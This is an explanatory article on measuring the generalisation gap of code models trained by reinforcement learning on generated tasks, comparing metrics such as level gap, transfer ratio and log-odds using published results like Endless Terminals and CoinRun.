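# Measuring how far reinforcement learning on generated coding tasks carries over to real software work

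## What is the generalisation gap of a code model trained on generated tasks?

A code model is a large language model that writes and edits software. Developers often improve such models by reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that was rewarded. The tasks may come from a program that can generate as many as developers want, each with an automatic check. Developers ultimately want the model to do real software work, such as fixing a bug that a user has reported in a large codebase. The generalisation gap is the difference between how well the trained model does on the generated tasks and how well it does on real ones.

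The question has become more pressing as reinforcement learning has spread. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) surveys systems that resolve reported issues in code repositories. Of its 39 representative models released since February 2025, 24 use reinforcement learning, while none of the four earlier models does. Real issues with a working test environment are scarce, so researchers supplement them with synthetic ones.

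### How the training works

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name. Earlier methods scored a model's answers with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a function that checks each answer and gives a fixed reward if it is verifiably correct and zero otherwise.

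DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described one widely known version in enough detail to follow a single training step. The training software draws 32 questions, and the model writes 16 answers to each, with some randomness so that the answers differ. A checker then scores all 512 answers. For a competition programming problem, it runs the submitted program against a set of test cases fixed in advance. Next, the software compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. If the rewards for one question are r₁ to r₁₆, the "advantage" of answer i is

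Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁…r₁₆) / (standard deviation of r₁…r₁₆)

Suppose 4 of the 16 programs pass, each earning 1. The mean is 0.25, so a passing program has an advantage of about 1.7 and a failing one about −0.6. The update raises the probability of the passing programs' text and lowers that of the failing ones, with limits on how much one step can change the model. If only one program in 16 passes, its advantage rises to nearly 4, so a rare success gets more weight. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to learning. DeepSeek-AI repeated this step 10,400 times.

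Work inside a repository follows the same pattern, but the attempts are much longer. The model opens files, runs commands, makes edits and finally submits a patch. In the standard setup that Jiang and colleagues describe, the checker runs the tests that should go from failing to passing and the tests that passed before and should still pass. The reward for the whole attempt is a single yes or no.

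The model is trained without correct solutions, and only the check ties the training to good software. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) regard running the code as the most faithful reward available for writing programs and resolving issues. They also point out that a program can meet its functional requirements and still be insecure or hard to understand. RLVR strengthens whatever passes the checks on the training tasks, so one has to measure how much of that is useful elsewhere.

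### Task generators

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) defines a task generator in a way that fits most of the systems in use. A generator is a triple E = (I, P, R), where I is an input template with blanks, P is a problem sampler and R is a verifier. The difficulty d is a whole number starting at 0. At difficulty d, the sampler draws random parameters p. Filling the template with p gives the prompt that the model sees, and the verifier for p turns any output o into a reward Rₚ(o). Both P and R are ordinary programs, so making a new task takes almost no effort.

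*ReSyn* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. At difficulty d, the sampler fills a square grid of side d + 2 with random integers from 1 to 9. The task is to find the smallest possible sum of the cells on a path from the top-left cell to the bottom-right one, moving only right or down. One grid at difficulty 2 has the rows 2 7 3 1, then 5 1 8 4, then 3 6 2 9, then 1 4 7 2. Always moving to the smaller of the next cells gives a total of 25. That answer receives no reward because the verifier computes the true minimum, which is 24 (straight down the left side, then along the bottom).

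In that version the model works out a number in text. A coding version would ask for a program, and this changes what difficulty means. One correct function handles grids of every size, so a larger grid is no longer a harder task, unless the time limit bites. The rules have to vary instead. An adaptation along these lines might be:

```
I     Write a Python function cost(grid) that returns the cost of the
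      cheapest path from the top-left cell to the bottom-right cell,
      moving right or down. Extra rules: {rules}

P_d   draw d rules at random from a list such as
        - diagonal steps (down and right at once) are allowed
        - a cell holding 9 costs double
        - three steps in a row in the same direction are forbidden

R     run cost() on 50 random grids; the reward is 1 if every answer
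      matches a reference solver, and 0 otherwise
```

All the tasks that one such template can produce make up a task family.

Generated tasks are attractive mainly because they are plentiful, but also because they save money and labour. Zeng and colleagues cite a dataset of mathematics problems, DeepMath-103K, that took roughly $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours to build. Jiang and colleagues report that preparing instances and environments for real repository tasks takes hundreds of hours of manual effort, and that attempts often fail. Generated tasks also let researchers control difficulty. This matters because questions that the model always or never solves give no signal, as the advantage formula shows, so a fixed set of tasks becomes less useful as the model improves. Zeng and colleagues start each family at difficulty 0 and add a harder level whenever the model gets 90% of the current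 hardest problems right.

Generators get their tasks in different ways, which affects how closely the tasks are likely to resemble real work. The oldest approach is to write the templates by hand. Zeng and colleagues built 400 environments this way, drawing on sources including programming competitions, mathematics and logic puzzles. An expert can make the checks dependable, and this is often easy because checking an answer can take far less effort than finding one, as with Sudoku. But according to He and colleagues, a small hand-made collection yields repetitive problems, which may fail to bring out more widely useful skills. These puzzles also state everything the solver needs, whereas a bug report may leave out much of it.

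A language model can do the writing instead. In *ReSyn*, He and colleagues gave a model about 100 topic keywords and prompted it to write eight complete generators per keyword, each with a sampler, a question template and a verifier. A judging model then checked for loopholes and badly specified questions, and a statistical test removed generators whose difficulty setting did not make problems harder. Of some 800 generators, 418 remained. In *Endless Terminals* (2026), a language model writes one task at a time, to be done in a command-line terminal, along with tests that check the result. The pipeline confirms that the tests fail before any work has begun, and keeps the task only if a strong model solves it at least some of the time. This approach covers more subjects than a team of engineers could, but only those a language model generates. Filtering by a strong model's successes also removes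 tasks that model cannot solve, which a real backlog of issues would still contain.

The remaining approach uses a program or a language model to insert a bug into working code from a real repository, and the task is to repair it. The project keeps its true size, style and tests, and one configured environment can be reused for many bugs. However, Jiang and colleagues note that the mutation defines the defect, whereas a real issue begins with behaviour that a user noticed and reported. They judge that such tasks drift further from real issues than tasks reconstructed from changes that developers actually made. This does not establish that training on inserted bugs carries over worse than training on puzzles. Inserted bugs may be closer to real work than any grid puzzle, and how well each carries over has to be tested.

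### Four places to take a score

Researchers can test a trained model on tasks that differ to varying degrees from those it trained on. For example, a model might have trained on the grid family above, with up to three extra rules, and on a few dozen other families.

The nearest test uses the training tasks themselves, so a high score might reflect either a method for solving them or stored answers. The next test, on an in-distribution set, uses new tasks from the same generator at the same settings, with combinations of rules that never came up in training. Success on these shows that the model has learned something that holds across the family of tasks. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, illustrates the distinction with multiplication. Someone who has memorised the tables can recall them quickly, but multiplying an unfamiliar pair of numbers requires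 having learned the procedure.

In-distribution testing assumes, as Lyle states directly, that the same process produces the training data and the test data. An out-of-distribution test set drops this assumption in some known way. For the grid model, it could contain tasks with five extra rules, or a family of tasks the model has never seen, such as scheduling jobs on a machine. To do well, the model needs skills that are not tied to its training templates. Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 of their 400 environments for this purpose and drew 50 problems from each. These are still generated tasks, however. The same team wrote the held-out and training environments on the same principles, and all of them have clear questions and exact checks.

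A real-world set contains tasks from actual software work, or tasks that people wrote to represent it. For example, a task might consist of a bug report from a public project and the project's code as it was on the day of the report. A model generalises this far if what it learned still helps when the wording and the kind of difficulty differ from the generator's. Of the four steps, this is the only one developers care about for its own sake, and a model could do very well on the first three without improving on this one.

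### Where the idea comes from

The practice of measuring such gaps developed in research on video games. In 2018, reinforcement learning researchers still usually trained and tested an agent on the same game environments. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* likened this to testing on the training set. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun, a simple platform game whose levels come from a generator, to separate the training environments from the test environments. The agent starts at the left and has to reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle.

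They trained nine agents for the same length of time. Eight had a fixed set of levels, from 100 up to 16,000, and replayed each level thousands of times or more. The ninth had an unlimited supply and played about two million levels, nearly all of them only once. They then tested every agent on unseen levels from the same generator. The table below shows the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs of the experiment. The last column is the second column minus the third.

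| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on unseen levels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 |

An agent trained on 100 levels plays those levels almost perfectly but fails on a third of new ones. The gap shrinks steadily as the number of training levels grows, mostly because the agent gets better at unseen levels. The gap also depends on the network. With a larger network, IMPALA, it is just as wide at 100 levels but is already down to 1.8 points at 4,000.

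Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the work to Procgen, a suite of 16 generated games, and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. They also showed that progress in training can be misleading. In one experiment, agents played levels in a fixed order, starting every episode at the first level and continuing until they failed, much as agents had long trained on Atari games. In most of the games the agents became competent on the first several levels, and their training scores rose. When the experimenters then presented levels at random, they found that the agents had become familiar with the start of the sequence but had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

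A narrow gap can mislead too. In some Procgen games, Cobbe and colleagues observe, the gap was small only because the agents played badly on both sets of levels. (More recently, Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, has argued that such gaps need comparing with the score of an agent that acts at random.)

These experiments measure the gap between performance on the training tasks and on an in-distribution set. That gap is the least worrying one for a code model with an unlimited task generator, since the last row of the table suggests that fresh tasks nearly eliminate it. The closest precedent for the real-world question is a 2018 experiment by Justesen and colleagues, which Cobbe and colleagues cite. Justesen's team trained agents on generated levels of several games and tested them on levels that people had designed. Performance on the human-designed levels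 depended strongly on which generator had produced the training levels, and more levels from the same generator would not obviously have helped.

### What changes with a pretrained model

A CoinRun agent begins as an untrained network, so it learned everything it can do on an unseen level from the training levels. A code model has already been trained on a great deal of text and code before reinforcement learning starts. The model in the *DeepSeek-R1* experiment scored 15.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, before its first RLVR step and 77.9% by the end. That final score, like a code model's score on real issues, combines earlier ability with what reinforcement learning added. Separating the two requires the same model's score on the same tasks before reinforcement learning.

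The model may also have seen the test tasks during earlier training. CoinRun's designers could generate levels that no agent had seen, but real-world test sets often come from public repositories, so the training data may include both an issue and its fix. Jiang and colleagues list this contamination among the known threats to reported scores on SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real GitHub issues.

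CoinRun's training and test levels came from the same distribution, so they were equally hard on average, and a difference in score could be attributed to the agent's familiarity with the training levels. Generated coding tasks and real issues are not matched in difficulty this way. A model might score higher on easy real issues than on hard generated puzzles, and so appear to have no generalisation gap, even if the training had not improved its ability to fix real software.

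## How is the gap calculated?

All the common measures of the gap start from four scores: the model's scores on generated tasks and on real ones, each taken before and after reinforcement learning. Researchers combine these scores in several ways, and the results can differ so much that the same model ranks worst by one measure and best by another. *Endless Terminals* is a convenient example because it reports all four scores for three models.

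### The worked example

In the *Endless Terminals* pipeline, a language model writes command-line tasks and their tests. To vary the tasks, the pipeline randomly picks a category (such as log analysis or database queries), a level of complexity and a scenario for each one. The model also writes a hidden record of the exact files and results that the tests will check for. It then sets up a container, an isolated environment with its own files and software, and has up to three rounds to fix a setup that fails its checks. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3, attempts each task 16 times, and the pipeline uses the results to filter the tasks. This removes about half of the candidates, leaving 3,255. O3 solved roughly half of these on all 16 attempts, so much of the set is easy for a strong model.

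The team trained three small open models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, whose names end with their size in billions of parameters. Their copy of Qwen3-8B had already learned to imitate 15,000 worked examples from a stronger model. They trained all three with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and the usual pass-or-fail reward. Each attempt could last up to 16 turns during training. For testing, they set the limit to 64 turns in the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and limits.

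The team held back some of the pipeline's tasks from training to use as the in-distribution test set. The real-world set is Terminal-Bench 2.0. People selected and checked its 89 command-line tasks, which cover fields from software engineering to security. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Generated, before | Generated, after | Real, before | Real, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
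| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 | 18.2 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7 | 53.3 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6 | 59.0 | 1.1 | 6.7 |

Scores on the real tasks are very low. One task out of 89 is 1.1%, so Qwen3-8B went from solving about one task to about six, and with so few tasks solved, luck could noticeably affect the measured gain.

### Measures in percentage points

Let g₀ and g₁ be the scores on generated tasks before and after training, and r₀ and r₁ the scores on real tasks. The simplest measure is the level gap, which uses only the trained model:

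level gap = g₁ − r₁

For Qwen3-8B, the gap after training is 59.0 − 6.7 = 52.3 points. The starting gap was 42.6 − 1.1 = 41.5 points, so about four fifths of the final gap existed before training.

The gain is the score after training minus the score before it, on the same test set. Comparing the gains on the two sets gives the gain gap:

gain gap = (g₁ − g₀) − (r₁ − r₀)

Rearranging the terms gives (g₁ − r₁) − (g₀ − r₀), so the gain gap is the level gap after training minus the level gap before it, or how much training widened the level gap. This partly corrects for the difference in difficulty between generated and real tasks. If the greater difficulty of real tasks lowers the model's score by 30 points both before and after training, the 30 points cancel. However, training may change the number of points lost to difficulty, and then the effect would not fully cancel.

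The transfer ratio divides the gains instead of subtracting them:

transfer ratio = (r₁ − r₀) / (g₁ − g₀)

A ratio of 1 means each point gained on generated tasks came with a one-point gain on real ones. A ratio of 0 means nothing carried over, and a negative ratio usually means the model got worse at real tasks.

| Model | Level gap before | Level gap after | Generated gain | Real gain | Gain gap | Transfer ratio |
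|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 | 16.0 | 14.2 | 2.2 | 12.0 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.5 | 49.9 | 42.6 | 1.2 | 41.4 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.5 | 52.3 | 16.4 | 5.6 | 10.8 | 0.34 |

Qwen3-8B has the largest final level gap of the three models and also the highest transfer ratio. These results are compatible because the two measures inform different decisions. The level gap shows how far off a prediction of real performance would be if it were based only on the score on generated tasks, which for Qwen3-8B is 52 points. The transfer ratio is more useful for deciding whether to repeat the training, because it reflects what the training changed. Qwen2.5-7B ends with nearly the same level gap, but training produced almost all of it, raising the model's score on generated tasks by 42.6 points while it solved only one more real task.

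The team's failure analysis suggests why Qwen3-8B's level gap is so wide. In five runs, the trained model never solved 77 of the 89 real tasks. On 39% of those it got stuck repeating the same commands, and on 26% it ran out of turns, with some overlap. On about half it stopped early with a wrong answer, often in a specialised field such as cryptanalysis where it lacked the knowledge. The team also concede that their generated tasks look more like competition problems than like the vague requests people make of an assistant. All of this can be true without the training having damaged anything, because a model that learns to handle log files can remain as bad at cryptanalysis as it was before.

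The gain gap can mislead when comparing models trained for different lengths of time. It equals the generated gain multiplied by (1 − transfer ratio), so it widens as a model trains longer and improves more, even if the share that carries over stays fixed at a third. The transfer ratio avoids this problem but doesn't show how large the improvement was. A model that gains only one point on each set has a perfect ratio of 1, even though it barely improved. The ratio is also unstable when the generated gain is close to zero, and it is positive when a model gets worse on both sets.

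The transfer ratio can also change as training goes on. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 64 competition programming problems and tested it on these and on progressively less similar ones. When reinforcement learning had brought its score on the training problems to about 50%, the model had gained 23 points on them and 9 points on unrelated problems. At about 80%, the gains were 55 and 15. With the training problems used as the in-distribution set, the ratio fell from 0.39 to 0.27 even though the model kept improving on unrelated problems, so a developer who stopped at the higher ratio would have the worse model. To compare training methods, Zhang and colleagues therefore pick versions of the models that score equally well on the training problems.

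### Splitting the level gap into steps

A researcher may have scores from all four of the places described earlier: the training tasks, an in-distribution set, an out-of-distribution set and a real-world set. If the trained model's scores on them are a, b, c and d, then

a − d = (a − b) + (b − c) + (c − d)

The level gap between training tasks and real ones, a − d, is the sum of the gaps between successive test sets, (a − b) + (b − c) + (c − d), because the middle scores cancel. The first term is the drop from training tasks to new tasks of the same kind, the second is the drop from those to generated tasks outside the generator's usual families or settings, and the third is the drop from generated tasks to real ones.

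*Endless Terminals* allows a shorter version of this calculation. The team plotted success on the training tasks as a curve, so the calculation starts with the in-distribution set. They also tested the models on the development set of OpenThinker, another project that trains terminal agents. That set includes both terminal work and general software engineering, such as resolving issues. After training, Llama scored 1.0% on it, Qwen2.5-7B 8.5% and Qwen3-8B 10.2%.

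| Model | Generated to OpenThinker | OpenThinker to Terminal-Bench | Total level gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.2 | −1.2 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 5.1 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.8 | 3.5 | 52.3 |

Nearly all of the drop appears when the models are first tested on tasks the generator didn't produce. Llama's negative step means only that it did slightly better on Terminal-Bench than on the OpenThinker set. Steps of opposite sign can offset each other, so the total can be small even when individual steps are large.

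Transfer ratios also differ on the OpenThinker set. Before training, Llama, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B scored 0.0%, 3.9% and 9.7% on it, so their gains were 1.0, 4.6 and 0.5 points. Dividing these by the gains on the generated tasks gives transfer ratios of 0.07, 0.11 and 0.03. Qwen3-8B had the highest ratio of the three on Terminal-Bench but has the lowest here. A possible reason is that its earlier imitation training came from the OpenThinker project, so it may already have learned much of what that project's test set measures. A transfer ratio depends on the pair of test sets as well as the model, and a different real-world set can reverse the ranking.

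Splitting a gap this way is an old idea. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by following the original recipe as closely as they could. Image classifiers lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on it. If L is the error rate, S the old test set, S′ the new one, and D and D′ the full distributions behind them, then

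L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first bracket is the effect of years of tuning classifiers to the old test set. The second is the effect of any systematic difference between the old and new images, such as difficulty, and the third is chance in drawing the new sample. Nobody can observe L(D) or L(D′) directly, and Recht and colleagues point out that one classifier's scores are not enough to divide the drop between tuning and a change in the images, so they had to compare many classifiers. The same limit applies to code models. In principle, part of the drop from generated tasks to real ones is due to overfitting and part to difficulty, but neither part can be calculated from the level gap of a single trained model.

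### Relative gains and the Transferability Index

A rise from 1% to 7% seems larger than a rise from 43% to 49%, although both are six points. Some researchers therefore divide each gain by the score before training, which gives a relative gain. The corresponding measure of transfer is

relative transfer = [(r₁ − r₀) / r₀] / [(g₁ − g₀) / g₀]

Qwen3-8B has a relative gain of 5.6 / 1.1 = 5.1 on real tasks and 16.4 / 42.6 = 0.38 on generated ones, a ratio of about 13. The same calculation gives 0.14 for Qwen2.5-7B. The ratio is undefined for Llama, which solved no real tasks before training, so its relative gain on them would require dividing by zero.

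Relative transfer equals the ordinary transfer ratio multiplied by g₀ / r₀, which is how many times higher the model scored on generated tasks than on real ones before training. The larger this factor, the higher the relative transfer for the same ordinary ratio. For Qwen3-8B the factor is 42.6 / 1.1, or about 39. The figure of 13 therefore largely reflects the model's starting scores, though it could be misread as showing that training helped far more with real tasks than with generated ones.

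The best-known measure of this type is the Transferability Index. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, devised it to find out whether training on mathematics helps with anything else. They sorted benchmarks into mathematics, other reasoning and tasks that need little reasoning. For each group they averaged the relative gains, and then they divided by the average for mathematics:

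```
ΔR(group) = average, over the benchmarks b in the group, of
            (trained model's score on b − base model's score on b)
            / base model's score on b

TI(other) = 100 × ΔR(other reasoning) / ΔR(mathematics)
TI(non)   = 100 × ΔR(non-reasoning)   / ΔR(mathematics)
```

Any value of the index above zero counts as positive transfer. Applying the index to a code model would mean replacing mathematics with generated tasks and the other groups with real-world task sets.

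Huan and colleagues' own results show that one benchmark with a low starting score can determine even the sign of the index. They trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems in different ways. The copy trained by reinforcement learning rose from an average of 27.7% to 53.8% in mathematics, and its index for other reasoning was +79.6. Another copy, trained to imitate a larger model's answers written without extended reasoning, reached only 32.3% in mathematics, yet its index was +741.5. Almost all of this comes from ACPBench, a planning benchmark on which the base model scored 10.7% and the imitating copy 69.3%, a relative gain of 548%. The imitating copy got worse on two of the three other benchmarks in the group, including one for code. Recalculating from the published scores without ACPBench lowers its index to about −25, while the index for the copy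 trained by reinforcement learning stays positive at about +15.

### Headroom and log-odds

Zhang and colleagues divide the gain by the room left for improvement:

normalised gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

On a scale from 0 to 1, a model that goes from 0.80 to 0.90 has a normalised gain of 0.5, because it has eliminated half of its failures. The normalised gain on real tasks divided by that on generated tasks is 0.15 for Llama, 0.03 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 for Qwen3-8B. The order is the same as for the ordinary transfer ratio, but Qwen3-8B's lead over Llama is much smaller because normalising adjusts for how much each model could still improve. On generated tasks, Qwen3-8B had only 57 percentage points left to gain, while Llama had 96.

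Log-odds are another option. If a model solves a fraction p of the tasks, its odds of success are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A gain in log-odds is the logarithm of the factor by which the odds grew. Training multiplied Qwen3-8B's odds of solving a generated task by 1.9 and its odds of solving a real one by 6.5. The log-odds gains are therefore 0.66 and 1.87, and dividing the real-task gain by the generated-task gain gives a ratio of about 2.8. Qwen2.5-7B's odds grew by a factor of 9.5 on generated tasks and only 1.6 on real ones, for a ratio of 0.2. Llama's ratio is again undefined, because calculating it would require the logarithm of zero.

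### Why the scales disagree

Qwen3-8B's transfer is 0.34, 13, 0.20 or 2.8, depending on the scale. The meaning of "the same improvement" differs between scales when the model starts from a much lower score on one test. The difference can be seen by calculating, on each scale, the Terminal-Bench score each model would have needed for complete transfer, with equal gains on both sets.

| What counts as an equal improvement | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
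|---|---|---|---|
| The same number of points added | 14.2 | 44.8 | 17.5 |
| The same share of failures eliminated | 14.8 | 48.9 | 29.4 |
| The odds multiplied by the same factor | 0.0 | 17.6 | 2.1 |
| The score multiplied by the same factor | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| Actual score | 2.2 | 3.4 | 6.7 |

Qwen2.5-7B falls far short of full carryover on all four scales, so the choice of scale hardly matters for this model. Most of what it learned on generated tasks did not help on Terminal-Bench. Qwen3-8B falls short on the first two scales and exceeds full carryover on the other two, so whether its improvement carried over in full depends on the scale chosen. On all four scales, more carried over for Qwen3-8B than for Qwen2.5-7B, at least with Terminal-Bench as the real-world set.

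There is a reasonable argument for using log-odds when the two test sets differ greatly in difficulty. In a common statistical model of exams, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the candidate's ability minus the question's difficulty. If this held, and all the tasks within each set were equally hard, a given increase in ability would raise the log-odds by the same amount on both sets. A ratio of 1 between the two log-odds gains would then mean that the trained model had improved equally on both, even if its scores had risen by different amounts.

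Actual test sets mix tasks that a model can almost do with tasks well beyond it, so the argument holds only approximately. It also assumes that performance on both sets depends on the same ability, which is much of what a study of transfer is meant to test. A developer who wants to know how many more bugs the model will fix needs the gain in points on real tasks rather than log-odds, which requires no comparison with generated tasks.

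### Ceilings and near-zero baselines

When starting scores are low, a small change in them shifts some measures much more than others. If Qwen3-8B had solved two Terminal-Bench tasks before training instead of one, with everything else unchanged, its transfer ratio would fall from 0.34 to 0.27, its log-odds ratio from 2.8 to about 1.8, and its relative transfer from 13 to about 5. The level gap would stay the same because it doesn't use the scores before training.

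Llama's zero on Terminal-Bench is the extreme case, because a score of zero has no finite log-odds. Statisticians often handle this by adding half a success and half a failure to each count, which gives Llama a log-odds ratio of about 1.0. Adding a tenth instead of a half gives about 1.8. Because the ratio depends mostly on the amount added, it is better to leave it blank and report the scores.

High scores on the generated tasks cause the opposite problem. In *Tmax*, an open recipe for training terminal agents, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) report that Gemini-3-Flash-Preview solved 92% of a sample of *Endless Terminals* tasks on a single attempt. A model that starts at 92% can gain at most 8 points there. If it also gained 4 points on real tasks, its transfer ratio would be at least 0.5, largely because its score on the generated tasks could rise so little. The log-odds scale distorts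 the ratio in the other direction. A rise from 92% to 99% is only 7 points, but it adds 2.15 to the log-odds, almost as much as Qwen2.5-7B's rise from 10.7% to 53.3%, so the generated gain would look very large and the transfer poor.

Ivison and colleagues also trained a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the *Endless Terminals* tasks. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revised version of the benchmark, rose from 20.5% to 28.4%. This gain of 7.9 points is larger than Qwen3-8B's 5.6, but the relative gain is only 0.39, against Qwen3-8B's 5.1. The two studies used different recipes and harnesses, so the comparison is loose, but relative gains clearly favour a model that scored near zero before training, even when a stronger model has learned to solve more additional tasks.

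### Averages over several environments

With more than one training environment, researchers need a way to summarise many gains. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained agents in one environment at a time and tested each of them in all five. Let bⱼ be the base model's score in environment j, and sᵢⱼ the score there after training in environment i. With K environments,

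held-in gain = sᵢᵢ − bᵢ

held-out gain = average of (sᵢⱼ − bⱼ) over every j other than i

overall gain = [held-in gain + (K − 1) × held-out gain] / K

A small model trained in a simulated web shop gained 72.6 points there and an average of 6.3 points in the four held-out environments, so its average gain across all five was 19.5. This overall figure depends heavily on the number of held-out environments. Going from five environments to 20 would raise the held-out share of the weight from 80% to 95%, and the overall gain could fall sharply without any change in the model. Reporting the held-in and held-out gains separately is clearer, although a gain in one held-out environment can still offset a loss in another.

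Transfer ratios can reasonably be averaged across models in two ways. The mean of the three ratios in *Endless Terminals* is 0.17, which gives each model equal weight. Dividing the models' total real gain by their total generated gain gives 0.12. This method weights each point gained equally, so Qwen2.5-7B counts for more because it has by far the largest generated gain.

### Comparison with the best achievable score

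In theoretical work, "generalisation gap" can mean something different again. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) considers a model that has earned the highest possible reward on its training distribution p. The gap is how far this model falls short of the best achievable reward on another distribution, q:

gap = J*(q) − J(q)

This gap is J*(q) − J(q), where J(q) is the trained model's average reward on the tasks q and J*(q) is the highest average that any model of that kind could reach. The formula doesn't include the score on the training tasks. If q consists of real tasks, the gap is how much average reward the developer has lost by training on other tasks. For example, if a model scored 40% on real tasks and 90% on generated ones, but the best achievable score on the real tasks were 45%, this gap would be only five points.

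Nobody knows J*(q) for real software. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, use a practical substitute: they train a second copy of the model directly on the test questions and call it the oracle. Their Oracle Performance Gap is

OPG = (oracle's score − ordinary model's score) / oracle's score

with both scores taken on the test set. On HeadQA, a set of healthcare exam questions, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 52.2% before any training. Reinforcement learning on the separate training questions brought it to 75.2%, and reinforcement learning on the test questions themselves to 75.6%, a gap of just 0.5%. With training by imitation, the gap on the same benchmark was 32%. Chen and colleagues conclude from the tiny gaps under reinforcement learning that such benchmarks no longer distinguish real generalisation from simpler pattern matching, since seeing the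 test questions in advance gave no advantage.

The equivalent experiment for coding would train one copy of a model on generated tasks and another on real tasks, then test both on real tasks. This would answer the developer's practical question more directly than any level gap, but it needs many real tasks with working environments, which are scarce. The oracle's score is also only a rough estimate of the best achievable score. Chen and colleagues' oracle, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on the test questions of a mathematics benchmark, improved only from 62.2% to 64.6% on those questions.

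### What to report

A published comparison should give the raw scores on generated tasks and on real tasks, both before and after training, and name the measure the researchers chose. Readers can calculate the level gap, the gain gap and every version of the transfer ratio from these four scores, but they cannot recover the scores from any one of those measures.

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents a recipe that filters out faulty generated environments and penalises unproductive loops. It reports gains from reinforcement learning 106% larger than an earlier recipe's on one terminal benchmark and 30% larger on another. These percentages compare two gains without showing how big either one was. For example, the largest model in Ivison and colleagues' study gained only 0.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, going from 43.6% to 43.9%. If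 another recipe added 0.6 points to the same model, its gain would be 100% larger.

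## How are the in-distribution, out-of-distribution and real-world test sets built?

How much we can learn from a gap between two scores depends on how the two sets of tasks differ. Researchers create that difference by excluding from training certain random seeds, a range of settings, a whole task family, another team's generator, or a body of real software tasks.

| Test set | What stays out of training | What a good score rules out | What it leaves open |
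|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | The seeds behind the test tasks | Stored answers, if there are no near-copies | Methods that work only for this template |
| Out-of-distribution: settings | Larger sizes, extra rules or new wording | Methods that fail outside the trained range | Habits tied to the template |
| Out-of-distribution: family | Every task from certain templates | A separate trick for each template | Conventions that all the templates share |
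| Out-of-distribution: generator | Everything another team's generator produces | Reliance on one team's formats and choice of problems | Skills that help only on neat, fully specified tasks |
| Real-world | Later tasks from unseen repositories | Learning that helps only on generated tasks | Other kinds of software work |

For a pretrained model, a good score here means a clear gain over the same model before training.

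### From new seeds to new generators

A program that generates random tasks usually takes a seed, a number that fixes its random choices. The simplest way to build an in-distribution test set is to reserve some seeds for it. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the standard version for Procgen, a suite of generated games. Agents train on levels from 200 fixed seeds, then play test levels drawn from all seeds.

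A test set also needs fixed difficulty settings, which is awkward when training difficulty adapts to the model. Zeng and colleagues trained a model to sort lists and tested it on 4,000 new problems spread evenly over difficulties 0 to 19. One comparison run trained on almost exactly that mix throughout, while the adaptive run started at difficulty 0 and worked upwards, so the test set was closer to the comparison run's training. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, and the adaptive run did about as well or better despite it.

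A researcher can next change the generator's settings. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of over 100 generators with three kinds of setting. Difficulty settings control properties such as the number of nodes in a graph, structural settings control properties such as the number of dimensions, and stylistic settings change names and wording without making the task harder. A model trained on the earlier grid tasks with up to three extra rules could be tested with five, on a three-dimensional grid, or on the old rules reworded as delivery costs on a street map. If it failed only on the street map, it had probably learned to recognise the original wording.

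Results are easier to interpret when each test set changes one thing. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models to pick the one correct program out of two to five candidates without running any of them. Weaker models wrote the training candidates, and every wrong program passed fewer than half of its tests. One test set uses programs by stronger models. Another uses wrong programs that pass 70% to 90% of their tests, and a third adds edits that make wrong programs look better and correct ones look worse. No coding problem appears in both training and testing. The sets also differ in unintended ways. The set with nearly correct programs has shorter programs than the in-distribution set and draws on 137 coding problems rather than 456.

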